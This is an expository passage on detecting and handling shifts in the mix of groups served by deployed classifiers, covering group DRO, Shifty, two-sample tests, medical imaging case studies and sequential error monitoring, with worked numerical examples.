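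Several newer methods infer groups from a model's mistakes. If a model has learned to judge birds by their backgrounds, it will get most waterbirds on land wrong, so its errors point to the minority groups. Garg and colleagues put this into a formula. Let ρ be the fraction of training examples in which the misleading feature agrees with the label, and ε the fraction for which the model does not follow that feature. The share of minority examples among the errors is then

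(1 − ε)(1 − ρ) / (ερ + (1 − ε)(1 − ρ))

With ρ = 0.95 and ε = 0.02, minority examples are 5% of the data but 72% of the errors.

The method sends the examples that the model classifies correctly to an "easy" branch and the others to a "hard" branch, trains a separate output for each branch, and can repeat the process. The hard branches received 82% of landbirds on water and 73% of blond men. In a set of skin images, where coloured patches are a misleading sign that a lesion is harmless, they received only 47% of harmless lesions without a patch. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 88.0%, compared with 63.3% for average-loss training. On a set of handwritten digits in which 8s are rare, the method did no better than average-loss training (93.7% against 93.9%).

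However, a hard branch does not always match a minority group. The easy landbird branch kept 92.3% of landbirds on land. If the rest went to the hard branch, it would contain about 269 of them at the training proportions, and only 151 landbirds on water. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that a large class can outnumber the real minority in this way. They also point out that the method fails if the minority is easy to learn, because the model then makes few mistakes on it.

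Another method, XRM, trains two networks on separate halves of the data and forms groups from the confident mistakes each makes on the other's half. According to *ProME*, group DRO on these inferred groups averaged 83.1% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments, compared with 83.4% using real group labels.

Kim and colleagues apply the idea to tabular foundation models such as TabPFN, which developers pretrain on many tables. These models predict the label of a row in a new table by comparing it with rows whose labels are known, much like a weighted vote. In the simulation described at the start, two minority groups each made up 5% of the training data. For a typical minority case, only 23% of the voting weight went to examples from its own group.

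One method clusters the training rows within each class by TabPFN's internal features, then uses group DRO on these clusters to adjust the 0.016% of the model's parameters that control the voting weights. In the simulation, the typical minority case's weight on its own group rose to 56%. On five real datasets, average worst-group accuracy rose from 47.9% to 72.6%. Training the same parameters with average loss gave only 47.3%, so the improvement came from the robust objective, not the extra training. The newer TabPFN-3.5 scored 49.3% without the adjustment and 71.5% with it, so a more advanced model did not solve the problem by itself.

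The method can also lower worst-group accuracy. On census data from Massachusetts, where TabPFN's worst-group accuracy was already 77.0%, the method reduced it to 70.9%. Kim and colleagues also report that mean accuracy across groups rose from 73.8% to 79.3% on the five datasets. But this mean counts every group equally, so overall accuracy may have fallen on a mix dominated by the large groups. A team should compare both versions on the mixes it expects before switching.

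### When the future shares lie in a known range

Group DRO protects against every possible mix, including a population made up entirely of the worst-served group. Hashimoto and colleagues compare their aim to the philosopher John Rawls's principle of doing the best for the worst-off, and acknowledge that critics consider it extremely risk-averse. A company that can rule out some mixes does not have to accept the trade-offs of protecting against them.

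In the threshold example, suppose the company is confident that B's share will stay between 10% and 40%. Training for the worst mix in that range, 60% A and 40% B, gives a threshold of 52, with error rates of 8% for A and 18% for B. Overall error is 9% at the present mix and 12% at the worst mix, whereas group DRO would give 13% at both.

*Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift* (Giguere, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) presents Shifty, a method that uses such a range to provide a statistical guarantee.

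1. The developers set a limit on some kind of error, a confidence level and a range for each group's future share.
2. Shifty trains a candidate classifier on part of the data.
3. On the remaining data, it weights examples to imitate a possible future mix and calculates an upper confidence bound on the error.
4. It searches for the mix in the range that gives the highest bound.
5. If that bound is within the limit, it returns the classifier. Otherwise it reports "no solution found".

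Suppose developers need 95% confidence that a spam filter will block at most 12% of honest messages. They test it on 2,000 honest messages, and it blocks 5% of the 1,800 from group A and 20% of the 200 from group B. If B's share of honest messages rose to 40%, the filter would block an estimated 11% overall. But the estimate for B depends on only 200 messages, so the upper bound is 13.1%, and Shifty rejects the filter if B's share could rise that far. It would accept the filter if B's share could rise no higher than 30%, where the bound is 11.1%. It would also accept the filter after a test on 10,000 messages in the same proportions, because the bound at 40% would then be 11.9%.

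Giguere and colleagues tested Shifty on US census records and on the entrance exams and later grades of Brazilian university students. Classifiers from earlier methods sometimes broke their fairness limits after the mix changed, but Shifty's did not. With enough training data, Shifty rarely failed to find a classifier, and its classifiers were as accurate as those without a guarantee. Finding no classifier is more useful than giving a false assurance, but the company then has to collect more data, narrow the range of future mixes or relax the fairness limit.

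*Improving Fair Training under Correlation Shifts* (2023) criticises Shifty for choosing among classifiers trained on the original data, and proposes changing the data before training instead. In the paper's tests, this method produced fairer classifiers than Shifty did, with similar or higher accuracy, even though Shifty was given the exact future distribution.

*A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon, 2026) gives a simpler calculation for one common measure, the fraction of people a classifier accepts. If a classifier accepts 80% of one group and 40% of another, each percentage point of the population that shifts from the first group to the second lowers the overall acceptance rate by 0.4 points. If a company expects the second group's share to lie between 30% and 50%, the overall rate will vary by at most 8 points. The company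 can reduce this variation by narrowing the gap between the groups' acceptance rates, without knowing what the share will be.

All these guarantees hold only if cases within each group stay the same and the future shares fall within the range. In the threshold example, the classifier trained for shares of up to 40% does worse than group DRO once B makes up more than half of all cases. A team's pre-release list of expected changes can help it set the range, and a cautious team will add a margin for unforeseen events.

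## Choosing groups to watch and detecting a change in their shares

Training for a range of future group mixes protects a classifier only while the real mix stays within that range, so its team has to notice when the mix changes. If the records include each case's group, the team can count the cases in each group. Otherwise, it has to compare samples of old and new inputs, which usually takes far more data. Neither approach requires correct labels for the new cases, and those labels often arrive months late.

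Few teams seem to do this. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration, in which only 9% of the tools had a plan for surveillance after release.

### Which groups to watch

A group is worth watching if a change in its share would affect the overall error rate. The effect equals the gap between the group's error rate and everyone else's, multiplied by the change in share. Suppose a classifier has a 5% error rate on most cases. Group C has an error rate of 30% and might grow from 1% to 2% of cases, which would raise the overall error rate by 0.25 percentage points. Group D has an error rate of 12% and might grow from 20% to 50% of cases, which would raise it by 2.1 points. If the team has time to watch only one group,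 it should watch D, even though the classifier has a higher error rate on C.

Groups that the law protects from discrimination, such as those defined by sex, ethnicity or disability, belong on the list even if their error rates look equal. The measured rates may be wrong, and the company may have to show how it treats these groups.

A group must also be large enough to measure. If a classifier gets 20 of a group's 100 labelled cases wrong, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 28%. With 200 errors in 1,000 cases, the range is 17.5% to 22.5%. A team can merge very small groups with similar ones or collect labels for longer.

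Differences in error rates can also point to the wrong attribute. Suppose a program errs on 5% of sharp images and 25% of blurred ones, whatever the patient's age. If 60% of older patients' images are blurred but only 10% of younger patients' are, the error rates are 17% for older patients and 7% for younger ones. This gap comes entirely from blur, so a new camera that took sharper pictures would change the overall error rate even if the patients' ages stayed the same. In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) show that even the best possible model generally performs differently on groups whose data differ. They suggest comparing the groups again after weighting them to match on some other variable. Here, matching on blur would remove the gap, so the team should watch blur.

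Pfohl and colleagues also warn that group error rates can be wrong if some kinds of case never get a label. A hospital may learn of a missed disease only if the patient comes back. If patients in group B tend to go elsewhere, B's error rate will look too low, and the team may leave B off its list. The team cannot detect this from the labelled cases alone, so it has to find out why the other labels are missing.

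### When nobody records the attribute

Many companies don't know their users' age or ethnicity. They can survey a random sample of users each month, although some people will not answer. They can also track data they already record that tends to correlate with the attribute, such as language setting, device or clinic.

Another model may be able to predict the attribute from the input. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) mention this possibility for ethnicity in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*. Such a model's mistakes hide part of the change. If the model recognises 80% of group B and wrongly assigns 10% of group A to B, a rise in B's true share from 10% to 15% will appear as a rise from 17% to 20.5%. People may also object to a company guessing their ethnicity.

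Roschewitz and colleagues add that counting how often attributes occur reveals only changes in those attributes. A team that tracks only age and sex will miss a change in scanners, so it also needs tests that compare the inputs themselves.

### Counting recorded groups

For one recorded group, a test of proportions is enough. Let α be the group's share of the training data and p its share of n new cases. The team calculates

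z = (p − α) / √(α(1 − α)/n)

The denominator is how much p typically varies by chance. If the true share is still α, z falls outside −1.96 to 1.96 only about 5% of the time, so the team treats such a value as an alarm.

The number of cases depends on the smallest change that the team wants to notice. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change from α to β, it needs

n = [1.96 √(α(1 − α)) + 0.84 √(β(1 − β))]² / (β − α)²

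For a rise from 10% to 15%, the sample size n is 316. A sample that size would include about 32 cases from the group under the old mix and about 47 under the new mix. The alarm sounds if the count from the group is at least 43 or at most 21. The table lists other sample sizes and the effect on overall error if the classifier errs on 20% of the group and 5% of everyone else.

| Change in the group's share | Cases needed | Rise in overall error |
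|---|---|---|
| 10% to 20% | 86 | 1.5 points |
| 10% to 15% | 316 | 0.75 points |
| 10% to 12% | 1,856 | 0.3 points |
| 1% to 1.5% | 3,536 | 0.075 points |

Detecting a change half as large takes nearly four times as many cases. The changes that need the most cases here also affect the error rate least.

Waiting for the overall error rate to rise would take much longer. When the group's share goes from 10% to 15%, overall error goes from 6.5% to 7.25%, and detecting that increase takes about 8,750 cases, all with correct labels. With the model described above that guesses the attribute, the share of cases assigned to the group goes from 17% to 20.5%, and detecting that increase takes about 945 cases and no labels.

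The figure of 316 cases assumes that the team knows the old share exactly, as it would after counting all of a large training set. To compare one month's sample with another's, the team needs 686 cases from each month. The formula also assumes that cases are independent, so the team should count people rather than images when each person has several images. The retinal images that Koch and colleagues studied include about four per patient, so 316 images would represent only about 77 people.

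A chi-squared test can check several groups at once by adding up (observed − expected)²/expected across the groups. Suppose three groups made up 60%, 30% and 10% of the training data, and a sample of 300 new cases contains 165, 90 and 45 from those groups. The expected numbers are 180, 90 and 30, so the sum is 1.25 + 0 + 7.5 = 8.75. If the mix had not changed, the sum would exceed 5.99 only 5% of the time, so the mix has probably changed.

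### Repeated tests and false alarms

A 5% risk of a false alarm is tolerable for one test but not for a test that runs every day, because the chance of at least one false alarm over 30 days is 79%. Testing 20 groups daily means 600 tests a month, which produce about 30 false alarms, and the staff will soon stop reading them.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests. A team that tests one group monthly for a year uses a level of 0.42%. It then needs about 540 cases a month instead of 316 to keep its 80% chance of noticing a rise in the group's share from 10% to 15%. With five groups it needs about 680, which is a good reason to keep the list of groups short.

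For larger numbers of tests, Dolin and colleagues recommend methods that limit the proportion of alarms that are false, even as new tests keep arriving. They also cite a medical study that used a cumulative sum chart, which suits small, lasting changes. Suppose a clinic sees 100 patients a day and expects ten from group B. Each day it adds the number of patients from B to a running total and subtracts 12.5, the expected ten plus an allowance of 2.5. If the total falls below zero, the clinic resets it to zero, and if it passes 12, the alarm sounds. False alarms would come years apart, but a rise in B's share to 15% would set off the alarm in about six days.

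Some companies use the population stability index instead:

Σ (β_k − α_k) ln(β_k/α_k)

A common rule is to raise an alarm when the population stability index reaches 0.2, regardless of the number of cases. This rule can be far too lax for group shares. If a group's share rises from 10% to 15%, the index is 0.02, and the share would have to reach about 27% to set off the alarm.

The same rule produces constant false alarms when batches are small. In *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) simulated 30 days of monitoring on census records whose distribution never changed. The index raised an alarm on all 30 days when each batch held 50 records, on 29 days with 100 records and on fewer than two with 200. Singh divided the values of each feature into ten bins, and with that many bins, chance alone gives an average index of about 0.18 in a batch of 50. The paper's tables also show the same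 number of false alarms from other tests with and without the Bonferroni correction, although Singh concludes that the correction reduced them.

### Why detectors of unusual inputs miss the shift

Many monitoring tools flag single inputs that look unlike the training data, so they miss a change in the mix of groups. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Koch, Schürch and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates this with handwritten digits and ODIN, a detector that flags an image when the classifier's confidence in its prediction is low.

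The researchers first trained a classifier on every digit except 5 and then showed it only 5s. ODIN flagged 80% of them. When they trained a classifier on all ten digits and again showed it only 5s, ODIN flagged 4%, although the mix of digits had changed about as much as it could. The researchers had set ODIN to flag 5% of ordinary images, so it flagged images slightly less often after the shift than before.

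Single-input detectors can be weak even when the images come from a different source than the training images. In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, Almansour and Tonguz (2026) trained classifiers on one collection of aerial photographs and applied them to another. One classifier's accuracy fell from 98% to 84%. Six single-input detectors distinguished the two collections with AUROCs of only 0.71 to 0.77.

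### Comparing whole samples

If nobody records the groups, the team can use a two-sample test to check whether a reference sample, such as the validation data, and a recent sample from deployment could have come from the same distribution. Three versions of this test are common for images and other complex inputs.

**The classifier two-sample test** trains a second classifier to tell old cases from new ones. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) describes the test in five steps.

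1. Label every reference case 0 and every deployment case 1, with equal numbers of each.
2. Shuffle the cases and split them into a training part and a test part.
3. Train a classifier on the training part to predict the 0 or 1.
4. Measure its accuracy on the test part.
5. Compare the accuracy with guessing. If the two samples have the same distribution, accuracy will be close to 50%, with a standard deviation of 1/(2√n) for n test cases.

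With 1,000 test cases, an accuracy above 52.6% is significant at the 5% level.

The size of a change in group shares limits how high this accuracy can be. Suppose group B grows from 10% to 15% and every input clearly shows which group it belongs to. The best strategy is to answer "new" for B and "old" for A, which is right for 90% of the old cases and 15% of the new ones, an average of 52.5%. In general, the maximum accuracy is one half plus half the total variation distance between the two mixes.

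Lopez-Paz and Oquab also give an approximate formula for the power of the test. If accuracy exceeds one half by ε, the chance of detecting the shift at the 5% level is

Φ((ε√n − 0.82) / √(¼ − ε²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For ε = 0.025, 80% power takes about 2,470 test cases, besides those needed for training. If B grows from 10% to 40%, the ceiling rises to 65% and 67 test cases are enough. In practice the inputs show the group less clearly, so the test needs more.

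**The kernel test** calculates how similar cases are to each other. A kernel is a function that takes two cases and returns a number, which is high if they are alike. The test statistic is the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD² = average similarity between two old cases + average similarity between two new cases − 2 × average similarity between an old case and a new one

If the two distributions are the same, all three averages match and MMD² is about zero. Suppose a kernel gives 1 for two cases from the same group and 0 otherwise. When the mix goes from 90/10 to 60/40, the averages are 0.82, 0.52 and 0.58, so MMD² is 0.18. When it goes from 90/10 to 85/15, MMD² is only 0.005.

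To check whether such a number could be due to chance, the team runs a permutation test. It pools the two samples, splits the cases at random into two new sets and recalculates MMD². It repeats this perhaps 1,000 times and raises an alarm if the original value is higher than 95% of the shuffled ones.

The result depends on the kernel. One that compares images pixel by pixel may barely distinguish patients with another disease from those without it. In *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2020) therefore train a neural network to choose the features that the kernel compares, using data not used in the test. They also prove that the classifier test is almost a special case of the kernel test, with a kernel that records only the classifier's output, "old" or "new", and discards its confidence. In their experiments, learned kernels detected more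 shifts than classifier tests did.

**Tests on the model's own outputs** avoid training anything. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) describe the procedure in *Failing Loudly*.

1. Run the deployed model on both samples and keep the probabilities it assigns to each class.
2. For each class, use a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the probability level at which the fractions of old and new cases below it differ most.
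3. Raise an alarm if any class's p-value is below 5% divided by the number of classes.

A team that stores only the predicted labels can use a chi-squared test to detect a change in their frequencies. Rabanser and colleagues simulated shifts on small images and found that testing a classifier's outputs worked best overall.

These tests detect a change in the mix only if the model's predictions differ between groups. Suppose a model predicts a probability of disease above 50% for 20% of patients in group A and 60% of those in group B. When B grows from 10% to 40% of patients, the proportion of all patients with a prediction above 50% rises from 24% to 36%, which is easy to detect. But if the distribution of predicted probabilities is the same in both groups and the model is wrong more often about B, the overall distribution will not change, however many errors the shift adds.

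### Three tests on retinal images

Koch and colleagues compared these three kinds of test in their 2024 study, using 130,486 retinal images from 31,805 patients in California. Their diabetic retinopathy classifier, described earlier, had a sensitivity of 0.79 for Indian patients, 0.66 for Latin American patients, 0.54 for White patients and 0.50 for Native American patients.

The lowest figure is the least certain because the test data included only 261 images of Native American patients. If the disease was as common among them as overall, about 37 of those images showed a case for referral. The figure for White patients is based on more than ten times as many images, so small samples alone do not explain the gap between groups. The researchers say the classifier was not good enough for clinical use. They built it to show why a change in the mix of patients could matter.

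They then simulated shifts by replacing the whole deployment sample with a single group. The table shows how often two of the tests detected these shifts after training on 1,000 images.

| Deployment sample | Group's share before | Classifier test, 50 test images | Classifier test, 500 test images | Kernel test, 500 test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only patients with other conditions too | 10% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
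| Only images of barely adequate quality | 40% | 47% | 100% | 42% |
| Only women | 60% | 4% | 4% | 18% |

In another comparison, the classifier test detected the shifts in image quality and in other conditions every time with only 500 training images per side. The test on the model's outputs did equally well at detecting the shift in other conditions, which probably affected the model's predictions directly. False alarm rates stayed near the intended 5% for all three tests.

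The shift to women only was much harder to detect. Only the classifier test detected it reliably, and it needed 30,000 training images to reach a detection rate of 79%. Doctors cannot tell a patient's sex from a retinal image, so the test had to learn a very faint pattern. A clinic that records sex could detect the same shift almost immediately. If 60% of its patients are normally women, the probability that ten patients in a row are women is 0.6%.

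Some ethnicity shifts were harder to detect than others. White patients made up 11% of the original data, and the classifier and kernel tests needed 100 training images to detect a sample of only White patients every time. Latin American patients made up 69%, so a sample of only Latin American patients was a smaller change. The classifier test needed about 2,000 training images to detect it nearly every time, and the kernel and output tests failed. All three tests easily detected images too poor in quality to read, which were absent from the original data. The classifier and output tests needed only 50 test images to detect them.

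The classifier test did best overall, which contradicts what Liu and colleagues reported. Koch and colleagues suspect this is because researchers have more practice training ordinary classifiers well. Their kernel test also used smaller images to save memory, but the classifier test still beat it on most shifts when both used images of the same size.

### Smaller shifts

Few deployments end up with patients from only one group, so the detection rates in the table are too optimistic for most real changes. Koch and colleagues also tested weaker shifts by giving low-quality images 5, 10 or 100 times their usual weight when sampling the deployment data. As the shift got weaker, detection rates fell more sharply for the other two tests than for the classifier test. Even the weakest of these shifts was large. If the low-quality images were the 40% rated barely adequate, a fivefold weight would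 raise their share to 77%.

Roschewitz and colleagues tested more moderate changes in chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal images, such as a fall in the share of women from 44% to 25%. They compared output tests with kernel tests on features from several neural networks. When the frequency of a disease changed, output tests did best, and feature tests detected fewer than half of the shifts on average. When the share of women in the chest X-ray data changed, output tests detected less than 5% of the shifts, no better than the false alarm rate.

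The performance of the feature tests depended heavily on which network supplied the features. Tests using features from the diagnostic model missed the fall in the share of women from 44% to 25%, even with many images, because that model had learned mainly to recognize signs of disease. Features from self-supervised networks, which learn from images without labels, worked much better. With 250 new images, the kernel test using these features detected an average of 85% of the changes in the share of women, and with 1,000 it detected all of them. Counting patients' recorded sex would detect the fall to 25% with 80% power using about 50 patients.

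Since the team monitoring a classifier does not know in advance what will change, Roschewitz and colleagues recommend running output and feature tests together, with a Bonferroni correction across them. With 1,000 new images, the combination detected nearly every type of shift more than 80% of the time. The combined test needs no training on new data, whereas a classifier test requires training a new classifier for every comparison. Features from a self-supervised network trained on everyday photographs worked well enough that a hospital would not have to build its own network.

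### The chest X-ray study

*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) includes a real change in the data. The researchers used 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 from a hospital group in Mississauga, Canada, and a model that detects 14 signs of disease. They ran kernel tests on compressed versions of the images, on the model's outputs and on both together.

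When COVID-19 arrived in March 2020, the model's average AUROC hardly changed, but the combined test detected a change at the start of the first wave and again at its end, each time with a delay. The test compared 500 X-rays from one 30-day period with 500 from an earlier one, with a 30-day gap between them. With a moving reference like this, the alarm stops once both periods contain the new mix, even if the mix never returns to normal. Slow changes such as ageing may never trigger it. A fixed sample from the training data avoids both problems, but the alarm then continues until someone updates the reference.

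Kore and colleagues also simulated smaller changes by replacing between 5% and 50% of a sample of 4,000 X-rays with images from one group. The combined test detected the change when they replaced 5% with images of patients aged 18 to 35, but for patients aged 65 or over they had to replace 30%. Part of the reason is that the same replacement raises a small group's share more than a large group's. Young patients made up 6% of the data, so replacing 5% of the sample raised their share by 4.7 points. Older patients made up 62%, so the same replacement would raise their share by only 1.9 points. This does not explain all the differences, since the tests detected added inpatients (57% of patients) more easily than added outpatients (19%).

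Sample size mattered as much as it did for the retinal images. A test on 4,000 X-rays became significant once the researchers had replaced 40% of the sample with men, but a test on 500 never did. A large hospital may take 4,000 chest X-rays in days, while a small one may need months. These results are much worse than those Roschewitz and colleagues got from 250 chest X-rays, probably because the two studies used different features, although they also used different data and measured success differently.

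Kore and colleagues conclude that performance figures are poor at detecting changes in the data. This does not show that the changes they detected were harmful, a question covered in the next section. They also point out that an audit can hide a harmful shift. If a hospital checks the model each month on 90 patients from group A and ten from group B, and the model's error rates are 5% for A and 20% for B, the hospital will measure an error rate of about 6.5%. It will keep getting that figure even after B has grown to 40% of its patients and the true rate is 11%. If the hospital also counted all its patients in each group, it would see that its audit sample needed to change.

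### Recent tests of monitoring tools

Two studies from late 2026 tested detection methods under more practical conditions, but neither isolated a change in group shares. In *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026) used a 137.5-million-row table from Trendyol, a Turkish online marketplace, and artificially changed the relation between inputs and labels. When the changes were strong, a fast approximation of the kernel test detected 80.4% of the changed batches and raised false alarms in 3.2% of the unchanged ones. When the researchers altered fewer than 0.6% of the labels, the test could not reliably distinguish changed batches from unchanged ones.

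A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on each column separately raised an alarm for every batch, whether or not the batch had changed. The alarms came from columns that behave like identification numbers, whose values differ between any two batches because of how the researchers drew the batches. A team should check its table for such columns before it starts monitoring, because even one can make the detector useless.

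Almansour and Tonguz compared free monitoring software on their aerial photographs. Tests on batches of 16 to 64 images generally detected the change of collection better than single-image detectors, and larger batches helped. The Cramér–von Mises test was already reliable with 16 images, but the geography and cameras had changed as well as the mix. The same test ran at different speeds in different packages, which matters for a drone that has to analyse its own images in flight.

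### Finding the group behind an alarm

An alarm from a two-sample test shows that the inputs have changed but, unlike an alarm from a count, doesn't show which group has grown or shrunk. Rabanser and colleagues suggest using the classifier test to find out how the inputs have changed. It scores each case by how likely it is to be new, so staff can look for what the highest-scoring cases have in common. If 40 of the top 50 images come from patients with cataracts, the team has found a group to start recording. This works less well for patterns people cannot see, such as sex in retinal images, but the team can still check the highest-scoring cases against any patient records it has.

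Roschewitz and colleagues automatically distinguish a change in how common a disease is from a change in the images. They estimate the disease's new frequency from the model's outputs, using methods described in a later section. They then resample the reference data to match that frequency and test again for a difference. If the difference disappears, only the disease's frequency has changed. If it remains, the images differ too. With 1,000 new images, the procedure correctly identified 95% of the changes in disease frequency and 85% of the cases where both had changed. It cannot distinguish new patients from new scanners, so the team still needs its log of sites and devices.

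## Judging whether a change does harm, and to whom

A change in the mix of cases can be large and still do no harm. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, give the example of a sepsis model that is used on more young adults over time. The training data include many young adults, and their risk is easier to predict, so the model's error rate would probably fall. A team that reacts to every such change may replace a model that works. It should choose a tolerance in advance, such as two percentage points of extra error, and count a shift as harmful only if the error rate rises by more than that.

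The overall error rate can stay steady while one group gets much worse results. Suppose groups A and B make up 90% and 10% of cases, and a classifier errs on 5% of A and 20% of B. If B's share then falls to 5% and its error rate rises to 35%, while A's error rate doesn't change, the overall rate stays at 6.5%. This can happen when the classifier's errors drive B's members away.

*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) describes a model with 85% accuracy at one hospital and 83% at another. A two-point difference may not matter to doctors, but if it came entirely from a group that makes up 10% of patients at both hospitals, accuracy for that group would be 20 points lower at the second hospital. A team therefore needs to decide how large a drop in accuracy it will tolerate for each important group, as well as overall.

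### Separating the mix from errors within groups

When both the group shares and the error rates change, the team can calculate how much each contributed. Let R_k be the old error rate of group k and R′_k the new one. Then

change in overall error = Σ (β_k − α_k) R_k + Σ β_k (R′_k − R_k)

The first sum is the effect of the new mix at the old error rates, and the second is the effect of the new error rates at the new mix.

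Suppose the shares of groups A and B go from 90/10 to 70/30, while their error rates go from 5% and 20% to 5% and 30%. The overall error rate rises from 6.5% to 12.5%. At the old error rates, the new mix adds 0.2 × (20 − 5) = 3 points. The higher error rate in B then adds 0.3 × 10 = 3 points. If we change the error rates first, the total is the same, but the higher error rate in B adds 0.1 × 10 = 1 point and the new mix adds 0.2 × (30 − 5) = 5 points.

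| Order of calculation | Due to the mix | Due to errors within B |
|---|---|---|
| Mix first | 3 points | 3 points |
| Error rates first | 5 points | 1 point |
| Average of the two | 4 points | 2 points |

The two orders differ because two of the six points arise only when both changes happen. An extra 20% of cases come from B, and each of these is now 10 points more likely to be wrong. *SHAPSHIFT* (Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues, 2026) handles a similar problem by averaging over all possible orders, a method known as the Shapley value. It explains changes in a model's average prediction, such as a bank's loan approval rate, rather than changes in its errors.

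The average divides responsibility fairly, but it doesn't show how much a repair would reduce the overall error rate. Bringing B's error rate back to 20% with B at its current 30% of cases would lower the overall rate by 3 points. Returning to the old mix with B's error rate still at 30% would lower it by 5 points.

Each part calls for a different response. If the cause is a change in the mix of groups, the classifier works as well as before on each group, so the team doesn't need to look for a fault. It can adapt the classifier to the new shares or work on B's error rate, which now has three times the weight in the overall rate. If the cause is a change in errors within B, the team should collect new labels from B and look for a new device, a change in record-keeping, a new definition of the label or a hidden subgroup that has grown.

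The calculation also needs enough labelled cases from each group. With only 50 cases from B, the apparent rise from 20% to 30% might be due to chance.

### Monitoring the error rate as labels arrive

If a team checks the error rate every day with an ordinary test, it will eventually get a false alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022) proposed a method that avoids this. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) explains and extends it. The method tracks the running error, the average error rate over all periods since release.

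1. Before release, measure the error rate on n labelled cases and calculate an upper bound on the true rate. One simple bound adds √(ln(1/δ)/2n) to the measured rate, where δ is the accepted chance that the bound is too low.
2. After release, update the running error as labels arrive, and calculate a lower bound on its true value.
3. Raise an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound from step 1 plus the tolerance.

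The lower bound is wide enough to hold at all times simultaneously with a chosen probability. If each of the two bounds has a 2.5% chance of failing, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%, however often the team checks. This guarantee requires no assumption about how the data change.

For example, suppose a classifier errs on 6.5% of 10,000 labelled cases before release. With δ = 5%, the upper bound on its error rate is 7.7%, and adding a tolerance of two points gives an alarm threshold of 9.7%. If the error rate after release is 12.5% from the first day, a single check at the 5% level would typically need about 380 labelled cases to get the lower bound above the threshold, and a bound that holds at every moment would need more.

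The running error reacts slowly to a late change because it includes the earlier months, when the error rate was lower. If the error rate is 6.5% for a year and then jumps to 12.5%, the true running error takes six months to rise by two points, even before any allowance for chance. Restarting the average every three months would cut this to about a month, but each restart needs its own false-alarm allowance. The same method can monitor each group separately if the team divides the false-alarm allowance among the groups.

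### Combining a few labels with many predictions

Labels are often expensive, while unlabelled cases cost almost nothing. Zhang and colleagues' extension uses a second model to guess the missing labels and then corrects for its mistakes. In its simplest form, the estimated error rate is

error according to guessed labels, on unlabelled cases + (true error − error according to guessed labels), on labelled cases

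Suppose the deployed classifier has an error rate of 9% on 1,500 unlabelled cases when measured against guessed labels. On another 100 cases with true labels, its error rate is 10% against guessed labels and 13% against the true ones. The guessed labels therefore understate the error rate by about three percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 9 + 3 = 12%.

This estimate is right on average even if the second model is poor, because the labelled cases measure its bias. A poor model only makes the estimate less precise. The method can also multiply both terms that contain guessed labels by a factor η, set from past data. If the guesses have been useless, η falls to zero and the estimate uses only the true labels.

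The guesses help more when the errors they imply correlate more strongly with the true errors. With 15 unlabelled cases for every labelled one, the researchers' formula for the best η implies that each label is as useful as about 2.5 ordinary ones at a correlation of 0.8, but only 1.3 at a correlation of 0.5.

In the experiments, the new method was modestly faster than the version that used only labels. Zhang and colleagues gave the monitor one labelled and 15 unlabelled cases per step. When they gradually added noise to images, the running error passed the tolerance at step 600. The new method raised an alarm at about step 760, the labels-only version did so at about step 800, and a monitor with no labels never did.

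In a test on a question-answering model, the researchers introduced harder questions from step 200. The running error passed the tolerance at step 280, and the alarms came at about steps 500 and 530. Alarms came earlier with better guesses, at step 509 on average with the weakest of five labelling models and step 450 with the strongest. The researchers accepted a 25% chance of a false alarm, which is high for a hospital, and a stricter limit would delay the alarms.

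The labelled cases must be a random sample of current cases. Otherwise the correction will reflect the old mix, as a fixed monthly audit does.

### Betting against an unchanged world

WATCH, a method by Prinster and colleagues, also needs the true label of each case, but it can react faster. It scores how strange each new case is, using a measure such as one minus the probability the classifier gave to the correct label. The case's p-value is the fraction of reference cases that are at least as strange. If nothing has changed, p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

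A conformal martingale can be pictured as the fortune of a gambler who starts with $1 and bets that each new p-value will be low. Under one simple rule, each bet multiplies the gambler's money by 1.5 − p, so a p-value of 0.1 multiplies it by 1.4 and a p-value of 0.9 by 0.6. If the p-values are evenly spread, the gambler gains nothing on average, and the chance of ever turning $1 into $100 is at most 1%. The team can therefore raise an alarm at $100 with at most a 1% risk that it is false. Fourteen p-values of 0.1 in a row would be enough to trigger it.

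An ordinary conformal martingale also raises alarms for harmless changes in the inputs. WATCH reduces these alarms by weighting the reference cases to match the new inputs. If the mix of groups A and B goes from 90/10 to 70/30, and the groups can be identified from the inputs, reference cases from A get a weight of about 0.78 and those from B a weight of 3. A companion test that uses only the inputs determines when this weighting begins.

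Together, the two tests help identify the cause. If only the companion test detects a change, the inputs have shifted but the weights can account for the shift. If only the main test detects one, the relationship between inputs and labels has probably changed. If both detect one, the inputs may have moved too far from the training data for weighting to work.

The weighting can also keep WATCH from raising an alarm when a change in the mix is harmful. If B's error rate stays at 20% while its share rises from 10% to 30%, the overall error rate goes from 6.5% to 9.5%. That rise exceeds a two-point tolerance, but correct weights account for it, so there is no reason for an alarm. An unexpected improvement, however, can set off the alarm, because the gambler can also bet on high p-values. The team therefore still needs to measure the error rate directly.

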